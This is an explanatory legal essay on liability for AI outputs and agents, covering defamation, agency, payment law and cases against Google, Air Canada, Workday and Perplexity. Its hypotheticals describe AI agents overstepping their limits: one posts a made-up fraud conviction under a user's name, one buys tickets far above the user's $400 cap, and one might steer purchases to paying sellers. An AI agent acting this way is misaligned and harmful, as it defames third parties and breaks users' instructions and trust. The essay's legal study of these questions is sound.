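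The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case as much stronger than earlier ones. Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence, and it has evidence of lost business. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google can dispute how much of the loss an AI summary caused.

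Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for the transfer. There has been no reported ruling since then on whether the summary was defamatory or Google was negligent.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have gone further than American ones. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26) after AI Overviews linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The underlying warning was about a different company, according to an account from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of mistake entity conflation, in which facts about one entity become a false answer about another.

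PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned much the same answer. The overview had its own headings, including one on how the alleged fraud worked and another on what readers could do about it.

Under German law, an ordinary search engine contributes only indirectly to harm from the pages it lists, so it is liable only if it fails to act after someone reports an obvious violation. But the Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI Overview. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court saw the overview as a new text containing claims that appeared in none of the cited pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

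Google argued that it owed only the lighter duties of a search engine. The court replied that courts had created those duties because nobody could use the internet without search engines, whereas people can manage without AI summaries because they still have the links. It also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answer themselves, since the overview read as complete and carried no visible warning. A prominent warning might therefore have helped Google, though the court did not have to decide how much.

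The ruling is provisional. It orders Google to stop repeating the claims but awards no damages. The publishers' task is easier than Starbuck's because a German claimant can get such an order without proving that the defendant was at fault. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 if it disobeys. It says it disagrees and plans to appeal, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, which cites Reuters. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

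Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, may settle the issue in another case first. Vetrugno reports that an appeal court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law on 12 May 2026 and allowed a further appeal. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had also held a company responsible for a chatbot's false statement.

### When an agent posts the statement

All these cases concern text that a company's own product showed to a reader or viewer. In the review example, the agent posts its text on someone else's website under the homeowner's name. That involves the website's host and the user as well as the agent provider, and Section 230 treats them differently.

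The review site has the strongest protection. It did not write the false claim about the builder's conviction, and it is protected whether the homeowner or the agent provider counts as the author, since each is "another" content provider. Under *Suddeth*, it would keep its protection even if its algorithm put the review at the top of the builder's page. US courts have generally applied Section 230 even after a victim has told the site that a post is false. The builder can ask the site to delete the review, but he usually cannot sue it for refusing.

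The site would be more exposed to liability if it used AI itself. Many sites now use AI to summarise their reviews, and a summary with the sentence "customers warn of his fraud conviction" would be partly the site's own work. The site could argue that it had only condensed what the homeowner's account posted. That argument is stronger than Meta's in *Bouck* because the false claim was already in the review. If the review said only "he cheated me" and the summary turned this into a conviction, the site would have introduced the false claim itself, like the editor who deletes "not".

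Defending such a case may also have become more expensive. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 3–0 against Meta and TikTok in litigation over social media addiction, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company a right not to be sued (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026). Masnick and Beadon object in *section 230*, a series of Techdirt posts, that the statute's main value was in ending bad cases early. A review site should still win against the builder, but if the trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss the claim, the site may have to go through a trial before it can appeal.

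The homeowner might also invoke Section 230, which protects a "user" as well as a provider. She would say that the agent provider's software created the accusation and that she only supplied the account used to post it. MJ Rathbun's operator could make the same argument about the attack on Shambaugh. The builder would reply that the homeowner was responsible "in part" because she set the task and gave the agent access to her review account. But the test is whether she contributed to what made the review unlawful, and she contributed nothing to the claim about a conviction. The argument is untested, and a court may dislike letting people avoid responsibility for their own accounts by having software write for them.

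Her position would be much worse if she had told the agent to "warn everyone that he's a convicted fraudster". The libel would be hers, and the agent provider could argue that its software had only passed on her words. If she had told it to "post an angry review", liability would depend on what the agent added. Writing "rude and overpriced" would have followed her instruction, but if the agent wrote "convicted of fraud", it would have supplied the unlawful part itself.

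In the original example, the user asked only for a refund. The provider therefore has a weaker claim to immunity than Meta had in *Bouck*, where the scammers had asked for adverts promising absurd returns. The provider's claim would be stronger if the agent had copied the accusation from somebody's forum post, since the false information would then have come from another person. A US court might protect a word-for-word copy, but the outcome is less clear if the agent restated the accusation as established fact.

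Even without Section 230, the provider can deny that it published the review by comparing itself to the maker of a word processor, who is not the publisher of the letters people write with it. The comparison fits an agent that takes dictation, but not one that decides to post a review, makes up the contents and sends it to a website without anyone seeing it first.

The disclaimer defence is also weaker than it was in *Walters*, where the journalist was the only recipient of the summary and had seen the warnings. In the review example, the homeowner saw the provider's warnings, but the customers who cancelled their orders saw only an ordinary review under a human name and had no reason to discount it as the work of a chatbot.

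The provider could have the agent label its posts as AI-written. A standard label would give readers some warning, but it would not show them which sentences to doubt, and a newspaper cannot avoid libel claims by printing "may contain errors" on every page. A label might work better where everyone expects unreliable text.

The builder's hardest task would probably be proving fault. Because he is a private person and had two orders cancelled, he should need to prove only negligence. The provider would cite *Walters* and present evidence of its testing and low error rate. The builder could answer that an agent needs more precautions than a chatbot, such as holding criminal accusations until the user approves them. If competing agents already had this safeguard, the comparison with industry practice that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would count against the provider.

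The builder would have to prove actual malice if he were a public figure, and perhaps to win punitive damages. The agent's logs might show that it searched the court records, found no conviction and posted the accusation anyway. A human reviewer who did that would have acted with actual malice. But under the rule that Adams applied, the builder would have to show that someone who worked at the provider had that knowledge, and nobody there had heard of him.

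Seeborg rejected a similar excuse in *Bouck*. Meta had pointed out that software reviewed its adverts, and he replied that giving the job to a program did not allow it to plead ignorance. That part of the ruling concerned aiding a fraud, not actual malice. The post on Goldman's blog also criticises Seeborg for passing too quickly over when a machine "knows" something. If courts look only at what employees knew, a provider could reduce its risk of punitive damages by keeping its staff from seeing what its agents write.

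A warning from the builder to the provider would help him only with later statements. If the agent then repeated the accusation for another customer, he could rely on his letter as Starbuck relies on his own. The letter would not show what anyone knew when the first review was posted, and he would already have lost the two orders by the time he wrote it.

A German builder could ask a court for an order against the provider without proving fault. Vetrugno thinks the Munich reasoning extends to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That reasoning partly fits the agent provider, which introduced the system and controls how it works. But Google displayed the overview as its own answer, while the review appeared as the homeowner's opinion. The provider could argue that the agent spoke for her, and whether that argument holds depends on whose agent the software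 legally is.

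## Agency law: Air Canada, Workday and Amazon v. Perplexity

Agency law sets out when one person's act counts as another's. When a letting agent signs a lease for a landlord, the lease binds the landlord even if he has never met the tenant. If the same rules covered software, the homeowner in the review example might be liable for a review she never saw.

Courts have given different answers about who is acting when software performs a task. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and a US trial judge let a job applicant argue that Workday was the agent of the employers it served. In 2026, a US appeals court held that when an AI agent shops on Amazon, the agent's user is the one visiting the site.

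### Authority to make contracts

The principal is the person who delegates a task, and the agent is the person who carries it out. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, requires both to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent acting within the limits of their authority can then make contracts that bind the principal.

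Actual authority is the power a principal gives an agent, in words or by implication. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would have charged $75. Because the boss named no courier, the assistant could reasonably believe that FedEx was acceptable, and so probably had implied authority to use it. In the ticket example, the buyer set a limit of $400, so a human assistant would have had no actual authority to spend $1,900.

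The seller might still hold the buyer to the sale through apparent authority, which is power an outsider reasonably believes the agent has because of what the principal said or did. Suppose a restaurant owner privately tells her manager to stop ordering more than $500 of wine at a time. A merchant who has filled the manager's larger orders for years and doesn't know about the new limit can make the owner pay for a $2,000 delivery. By putting the manager in charge and paying the earlier bills, she led the merchant to believe the manager could place such orders. She can try to recover her loss from the manager, who broke her instructions.

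A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. If the ticket buyer found out the price and went to the concert anyway, he could hardly deny the purchase. Whether he authorised the card payment is a separate question of payment law.

### Responsibility for wrongs

The pizzeria in the earlier example is liable for the harm its courier causes because he is an employee acting within the scope of his work. Under the Restatement, an agent is an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work.

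Many agents are independent contractors instead, and whoever hires them is not normally liable for wrongs they commit in their work. An exception applies to wrongs, including defamation, that an agent commits by using apparent authority. If an outside lawyer, speaking for a company, told reporters a damaging lie about a rival firm, the company could be liable even if it had never approved the statement.

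### Software as an instrument

These rules apply to agents who are human beings or companies. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It is an instrumentality of whoever uses it, and its malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user expected it. The comment describes the position "at present" and dates from 2006, when no program could take a request for a refund and decide to publish a review.

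If the software is only an instrument, someone still has to decide whose instrument it is. The homeowner uses it to get her money back, and the agent provider uses it to deliver a service it sells. Because the provider is a company, it can be her agent in the legal sense, even though its software cannot.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, ruled out claims after travel.

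In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, because a company is ordinarily liable for what its sales staff tell customers.

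Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument without using agency law. He treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for all the information there. He then found Air Canada negligent. It owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and it had not explained why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

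The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the chatbot's wrong answer. A company that presented records of careful testing might do better, as OpenAI did in *Walters*. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision that binds no other court.

The Air Canada decision is hard to apply to the review example because the airline both offered the chatbot and was the business it represented. With a consumer AI agent, the provider and the user are different parties. The false review appeared under the homeowner's name, much as the chatbot's answer appeared under the airline's, but only the provider chose the system and could test it.

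### Workday as the employers' agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers. US laws against hiring discrimination apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

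Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory in July 2024, at a stage where she had to assume that his allegations were true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact, that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage whatever anyone intended. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) quotes her central point, that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. That employer has made the decision himself, so the company that sold the spreadsheet is not his agent.

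The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday the company, so the ruling does not contradict the Restatement's position on programs. She also found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes between delegating a task to an automated system and delegating it to a person.

Mobley's theory is weakest on control, because an employer cannot see how Workday's software ranks people or direct it case by case. Chang replies that the Restatement requires only a right of control, which a principal keeps even if it never uses it. Workday's customers can turn features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

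Chang would identify the agent by asking who was given the decision. In *Walters*, the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, so ChatGPT was only a tool. A firm that releases an open-source model is not the agent of the people who run the model, because the firm has not agreed to do anything for them. By this test, a company whose AI agent posts or buys without the user's approval looks more like Workday than the seller of a spreadsheet.

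Desai and Riedl list the duties that agents owe their principals, including loyalty, reasonable care and staying within actual authority. If the provider were legally the ticket buyer's agent, he could claim the extra $1,500 because it had exceeded its instructions, subject to its terms of service.

But Lin was interpreting statutes that mention agents, and nobody has yet proved Mobley's allegations. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join his age discrimination claim as a group. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In June 2026, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin had again refused to throw out the case. She granted part of Workday's motion but denied most of it, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

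More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported the same results whether or not the employer had switched on the disputed features. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

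Workday also argues that a court would have to decide agency separately for each job, because each employer configures the software and decides whom to reject. If the judge agrees, a consumer agent's legal status might also depend on its settings. The provider could be the legal agent of a user who lets the product buy on its own, but only a supplier of tools to a user who approves every purchase made with the same product.

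California's employment rules have included a version of Mobley's theory since October 2025. They define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even through an automated decision system. Chang sees this as strong support for the theory, but the rules cover only employment.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser then makes the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit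 reverses injunction*, 2026).

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. She held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs.

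On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the order. They reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that "whoever" means a person. In their view the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the user's browser communicated with Amazon, they concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

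Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

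Calling the Assistant a tool ruled out the software as the party that accessed Amazon, but left open whether that party was Perplexity or the user. The deciding fact was that the user's computer stood between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. The judges distinguished *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The result could therefore change if an agent were built differently. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that an AI company might itself be accessing a site if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. OpenAI's Dots could be such a case, because they run in the cloud and their requests presumably reach a shop from there rather than from the user's laptop.

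The judges limited their ruling to computer-access law and the facts before them. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". They also decided only whether Amazon's chance of winning was high enough to justify an order before trial.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the product "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

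### What the tool label does to the user

In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman points out that clearing Perplexity leaves its users exposed, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might sue them under the same statutes. The judges wanted to protect users from criminal liability, but under their reasoning the user is the only person on these facts who could have broken the law.

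A shopper would have a good defence, since she is using her own account and password. But the judges did not decide whether Amazon can allow her access while forbidding her to use an agent. They noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, so she could also face a contract claim. Amazon has little reason to sue customers over ordinary purchases, and closing an account would be cheaper.

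Goldman cites two older disputes over who performs an act online. In *Cablevision*, a cable company stored recordings on its own machines, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce seats, and Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for example by routing their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster could not easily block them. He thinks courts may now look closely at how much an AI company does for its users, with unpredictable results and high legal costs.

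The *Amazon* reasoning is less useful to a provider in a libel case. The anti-hacking claim depended on who entered Amazon's computers. In tort, several people can be responsible for the same harm, so finding that the homeowner posted the review would not clear the provider. The builder would argue that the provider's system invented the conviction, and in *Bouck* Judge Seeborg readily treated AI-written wording as Meta's own. Calling the agent a tool might even help the builder, because the maker of a defective tool can be liable to the people it injures.

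Calling the agent a tool also gives the homeowner some protection in tort. Nobody is vicariously liable for a tool, so the builder would have to prove that she was at fault herself.

Contract law is harsher on the user. If the software is only an instrument, an order sent through it is the user's own, and the ticket buyer cannot argue that his agent lacked authority. He would have to argue that he made a mistake, and that defense seldom succeeds against a seller who had no reason to suspect one. So treating the software as an instrument could excuse the homeowner from paying for a libel but hold the ticket buyer to his purchase.

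### Agency law as a guide

Most scholars who apply agency law to AI use it as a source of ideas and do not propose that courts enforce it against software. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone delegates to a machine. The agent may have information its principal lacks, have too much discretion, or serve somebody else's interests.

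Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling employees will work on AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus, check an employee's work or threaten dismissal, but software has no salary to lose and may finish a task before anyone checks it. He concludes that they have no simple equivalents for AI agents and calls for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

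Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, also use agency law by analogy, but they are more confident about engineering. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". A human agent has a legal duty to stay within their authority, but a programmer can make some actions impossible for a software agent. Much online trade already runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain kinds of request from other software. A ticket seller's API could refuse any agent's order that did not include a spending limit.

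They criticise Kolt for overlooking such methods and for concentrating on harm to principals, when agency law also protects the outsiders agents deal with. But their solution has gaps. The Assistant operates web pages designed for people, so it can bypass any limits in a shop's API. An API for posting reviews could check a review's length and format, but not whether a builder had a criminal record.

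Desai and Riedl find that agency law's duty of loyalty is missing from computer science, and they want developers to train models to respect it. The duty could matter, for example, because Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale. A human agent acting for a buyer would normally need the buyer's consent to take a commission from the seller. An AI agent trained only to complete purchases might steer its user towards sellers who pay.

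They also warn against going further and treating software as a legal agent, because this could lead to legal personhood for software, which would give it rights of its own and shield the companies behind it. They cite Air Canada's defence as an example of where this might lead.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the problem that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, but an AI program has no intentions in the human sense. A company could therefore escape liability by using software to do what its employees would be liable for doing. Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct. A court might presume that a program intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or apply a standard of reasonable care or strict liability. The people and organisations that design,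 deploy and use the program would be liable.

Their approach would change the libel cases most for public figures. Starbuck has to prove actual malice by particular people at Google. Ayres and Balkin argue that the actual malice rule exists so that fear doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs, and that a program cannot be frightened. They compare an AI system that defames someone to a defectively designed product. One objection is that a company afraid of libel suits may restrict what its system writes about public figures, and its users would learn less.

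Desai and Riedl object to the language of this proposal because they think ascribing intentions to programs encourages readers to credit software with human abilities. They accept, however, that Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on people. The two sides disagree more about how to describe the software than about who should pay. Neither side settles how to divide a loss between the homeowner who used the agent and the company that designed it.

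### Making the consumer vicariously liable

Suppose the homeowner had employed a personal assistant who, to put pressure on the builder, falsely posted that he had a conviction. She would probably be liable, because the assistant would have been doing her work, however badly. Vicarious liability applies to households as well as businesses, so a family can be liable for a careless driver it employs. It seems unfair for the builder to lose this claim because she used software instead. She wanted the refund, she chose to delegate the task, and the builder knows where to find her if he sues.

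The main objection to holding the user liable is that she cannot supervise an AI agent as an employer supervises staff. An employer chooses and trains people and corrects their habits. The user can approve an action or withdraw a permission, but she cannot retrain the model or inspect how it makes decisions, and the provider may replace it without asking her. She is also less able than a company to insure against the loss or spread it over many customers.

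Chang's argument that an unused right of control is enough does not fit a consumer well, because he is writing about employers that negotiate contracts with Workday and can audit its results. He also acknowledges that some courts require more control over an employee than over other agents. In *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020), a federal appeals court contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the much more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee. A consumer with a permissions screen has something closer to the minimal level.

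On that view, the homeowner is more like a taxi passenger than an employer. A passenger can choose the destination and tell the driver to stop, but does not have to pay when the driver hits a cyclist. Yao's comparison of AI agents with independent contractors leads to the same result.

The comparison with a taxi is weaker where the AI agent speaks in the user's name. The builder could invoke the exception for wrongs committed through apparent authority, which applies even to contractors. By connecting her review account, the homeowner gave readers reason to believe that whatever appeared there came from her. This is probably his best argument for vicarious liability, but it still requires that an agent in the legal sense committed a wrong. If that agent is the provider, he must first prove his libel claim against the provider, including fault. The homeowner could then be liable alongside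 the provider and could ask it to reimburse her.

If a court instead treated the software itself as the agent, it could use Ayres and Balkin's objective standards to decide whether the program had done wrong. It could compare the agent's conduct with that of a careful human assistant, who would have checked the court records before accusing anyone of fraud. But that comparison tests how well the provider built its product, so making the homeowner pay when the agent falls short would hold her strictly liable for the provider's engineering.

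The objection about supervision is weaker when the user had a real chance to supervise the agent and declined, as MJ Rathbun's operator did by telling the agent to answer comments without asking first. But in that case the victim is complaining about the user's own conduct, which a negligence claim already covers.

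## When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

The buyer in the ticket example, whose agent paid $1,900 despite a $400 limit, can try to recover the money from the seller, his bank or the agent provider. The seller must repay him only if he can undo the contract, and the bank only if he can show that the payment was unauthorised. If neither has to repay him, he may still have a claim against the provider. Lawyers expect litigation over payments by AI agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, but no US court appears to have decided a case like his.

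### The contract with the seller

US law recognised contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states, gives electronic records and signatures the same force as paper ones. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. New York's own statute and the federal E-SIGN Act have much the same effect there.

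The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to someone else's, without a person reviewing it. A shopping agent fits this definition well. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", in the wording of New Hampshire's version (Counsel Stack, *New Hampshire Statutes*, 2026). The ticket buyer therefore cannot escape the contract just because he never saw the order.

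The official comments to the Act treat an electronic agent as a tool and make its user responsible for the results. In their example, a business programs a computer to order stock when supplies run low, and the order counts as the business's own, just as if an employee had typed it.

The ticket buyer could reply that, unlike a stock computer, his agent did the opposite of what its owner told it to do. According to the comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. He used the agent but did not program it, and the only intention he expressed was to spend no more than $400. Proskauer points out that the comments seem to be based on the assumption that the programmer and the user want the same thing, which is untrue if the developer built the agent to favour a particular shop.

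The drafters foresaw software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts might interpret the definition accordingly, but they offered no other rule for it. Proskauer's examples include an agent that buys £250 running shoes after its user set a limit of $100. The firm concludes that responsibility seems to fall on the user by default. A court would have good reason to agree in the ticket example, because cancelling the sale would make the seller bear the loss for a limit it had no way of seeing.

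### The rule for correcting errors

Section 10 of the Act lets consumers cancel some mistaken orders. Suppose a woman buying tickets online types 12 instead of 2, and the site charges her card without first showing a summary. She can cancel if she promptly tells the seller about the mistake, takes reasonable steps to return the tickets, and has not used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions. It can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, because the rule applies only if the seller's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error.

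The ticket buyer made no such slip, since he meant to say $400. The rule covers an "error made by the individual", and the comments classify a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which falls outside it. The seller's website probably also displayed the total before payment, and the buyer's agent clicked through. The buyer could argue that he had no chance to correct the mistake because no human saw the screen. But by displaying the total, the seller would have taken the precaution that the rule is meant to encourage.

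The rule makes sense when a person deals with an unattended machine, because the business running the machine can build in a check. In the ticket example, the faulty machine was acting for the buyer. He could not redesign it, and the agent provider, which could, was not a party to the sale.

Some states have changed the wording in ways that might help the buyer. Vermont's version, in Justia's *2019 Vermont Statutes* (2019), covers errors made by the individual "or on the part of the individual". Nevada's covers any "error made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", according to Public.Law's *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error*, and does not specify who must make it. A buyer in Nevada could argue that his own agent's overspending qualifies. He would still face the objection that the seller's checkout screen gave a chance to correct the error, and he would have to return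 the tickets unused. The comments to the uniform text add that a buyer cannot cancel if the goods have changed in value before he can return them, a particular problem with concert tickets.

Another part of section 10 does apply to machine errors. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can cancel an order containing an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose a ticket site had agreed to check every AI agent's order against the limit sent with it. If the agent sent the $400 limit and the site failed to check it, the buyer would have a strong case for canceling. Without such an agreement, he has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

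A mistake is seldom a defence against a seller who had no reason to suspect it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for two expensive seats at the listed price looks normal, so the contract for the tickets probably stands. Proskauer gives a hypothetical example of a more obvious mistake, in which an agent told to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food orders 101 two-packs. A pet shop might have reason to question that order from a household.

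### Paying by debit card

The bank's duty to refund him depends partly on the kind of card. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and that gives the consumer no benefit (eCFR). The agent's actual authority was limited to $400, so on that definition alone he might expect a refund.

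But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of getting into the account), until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. In its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, says that a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person spends too much.

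BankersOnline, an advice site for bank staff, describes a customer who gave her daughter her card details to pay legal fees and nothing else. The daughter also used them to pay her boyfriend's bail. BankersOnline said the bank did not have to refund the bail payment. The ticket buyer's position is much like the mother's, except that he trusted software rather than a relative.

The exception fits software awkwardly because a "person" in Regulation E is a human being or an organisation, as the text on Lexaris shows. This does little to help the buyer, because the payment counts as authorised whether or not his agent is only a tool. If it is, he made the payment himself. If the agent provider initiated the payment, he gave that company access to his card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the question as largely settled between customers and their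 banks.

The user could try arguing that he never handed over his card, because his agent paid with a token or a one-time card. If the token worked only for purchases he had approved, he might say that he had given the agent no means of making this purchase. A bank would answer that "other means of access" is broad enough to include a token that draws on his account.

If he won that argument, Regulation E would cap his loss. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for no more than $50. The cap rises to $500 for someone who waits longer, but the extra liability covers only later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. Because there was only one payment, of $1,900, the buyer would lose at most $50 even if he reported it on the fifth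 day.

The higher cap would matter if the agent kept spending. Suppose it made another unauthorised purchase for $900 on the fourth day, before he contacted the bank. He would be liable for $50 plus $900, which the cap reduces to $500. If he doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, he can be liable without limit for later payments that a report would have stopped.

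If the payment counts as authorised, which is more likely, the bank owes him nothing. He has paid $1,900 and has the tickets. If he goes to the concert and the tickets were worth $400 to him, he is $1,500 worse off. If he resells them for $1,200, he loses $700, and if he can neither use nor sell them, he loses the full $1,900. He could claim that the payment was unauthorised only if he gave up the tickets, because a consumer who benefits from a payment cannot call it unauthorised.

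### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorised use more narrowly. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* requires that the person using the card lack "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A bank can therefore rely on apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider reasonably believed, even if the agent exceeded its actual limit. State law determines whether that authority exists. A comment to the regulation also makes cardholders liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds their instructions, as with debit cards.

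If the purchase counted as unauthorised, the cap would again be $50. But the cardholder owes nothing for an internet order in which someone without authority used only the card number and other details printed on the card. In that case, the ticket buyer would recover the whole $1,900. If the purchase was authorised, his loss is the same as with a debit card, unless he has another ground for disputing the charge.

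A consumer can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that he did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects people who dislike what their agents bought to claim one of these grounds. When the consumer wins, the merchant usually bears the loss. The ticket buyer could say that he never accepted the tickets, but the seller would reply that it delivered what his agent ordered.

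A cardholder can also raise most complaints he has against a seller as a defence to paying the card company. He must first try to settle the matter with the seller, and he can withhold only what he still owes for the purchase. The price must have been more than $50, and the sale must have taken place in his home state or within 100 miles of his address. State law decides where an internet sale took place. This defence would help if the seller had sent tickets for the wrong night, but not if the seller had done nothing wrong and the agent had ignored a limit.

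### Overspending, misreading and fraud

The ticket buyer has an unusually clear complaint because he set a price limit and the agent exceeded it. His position would be weaker if he had asked for "two good seats" without naming a price. Good seats may cost $1,900, and he would have left the choice to the agent, so it might have had implied authority to buy them.

Goodwin describes an agent that books a connecting flight matching every preference its user selected, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck luggage. The user could argue that he obviously wanted a trip he could complete. Nobody can list every such condition beforehand, and an agent that asks about all of them saves its user little work. A bank is unlikely to treat the purchase as unauthorised, so any dispute over what the user meant would be with the agent provider.

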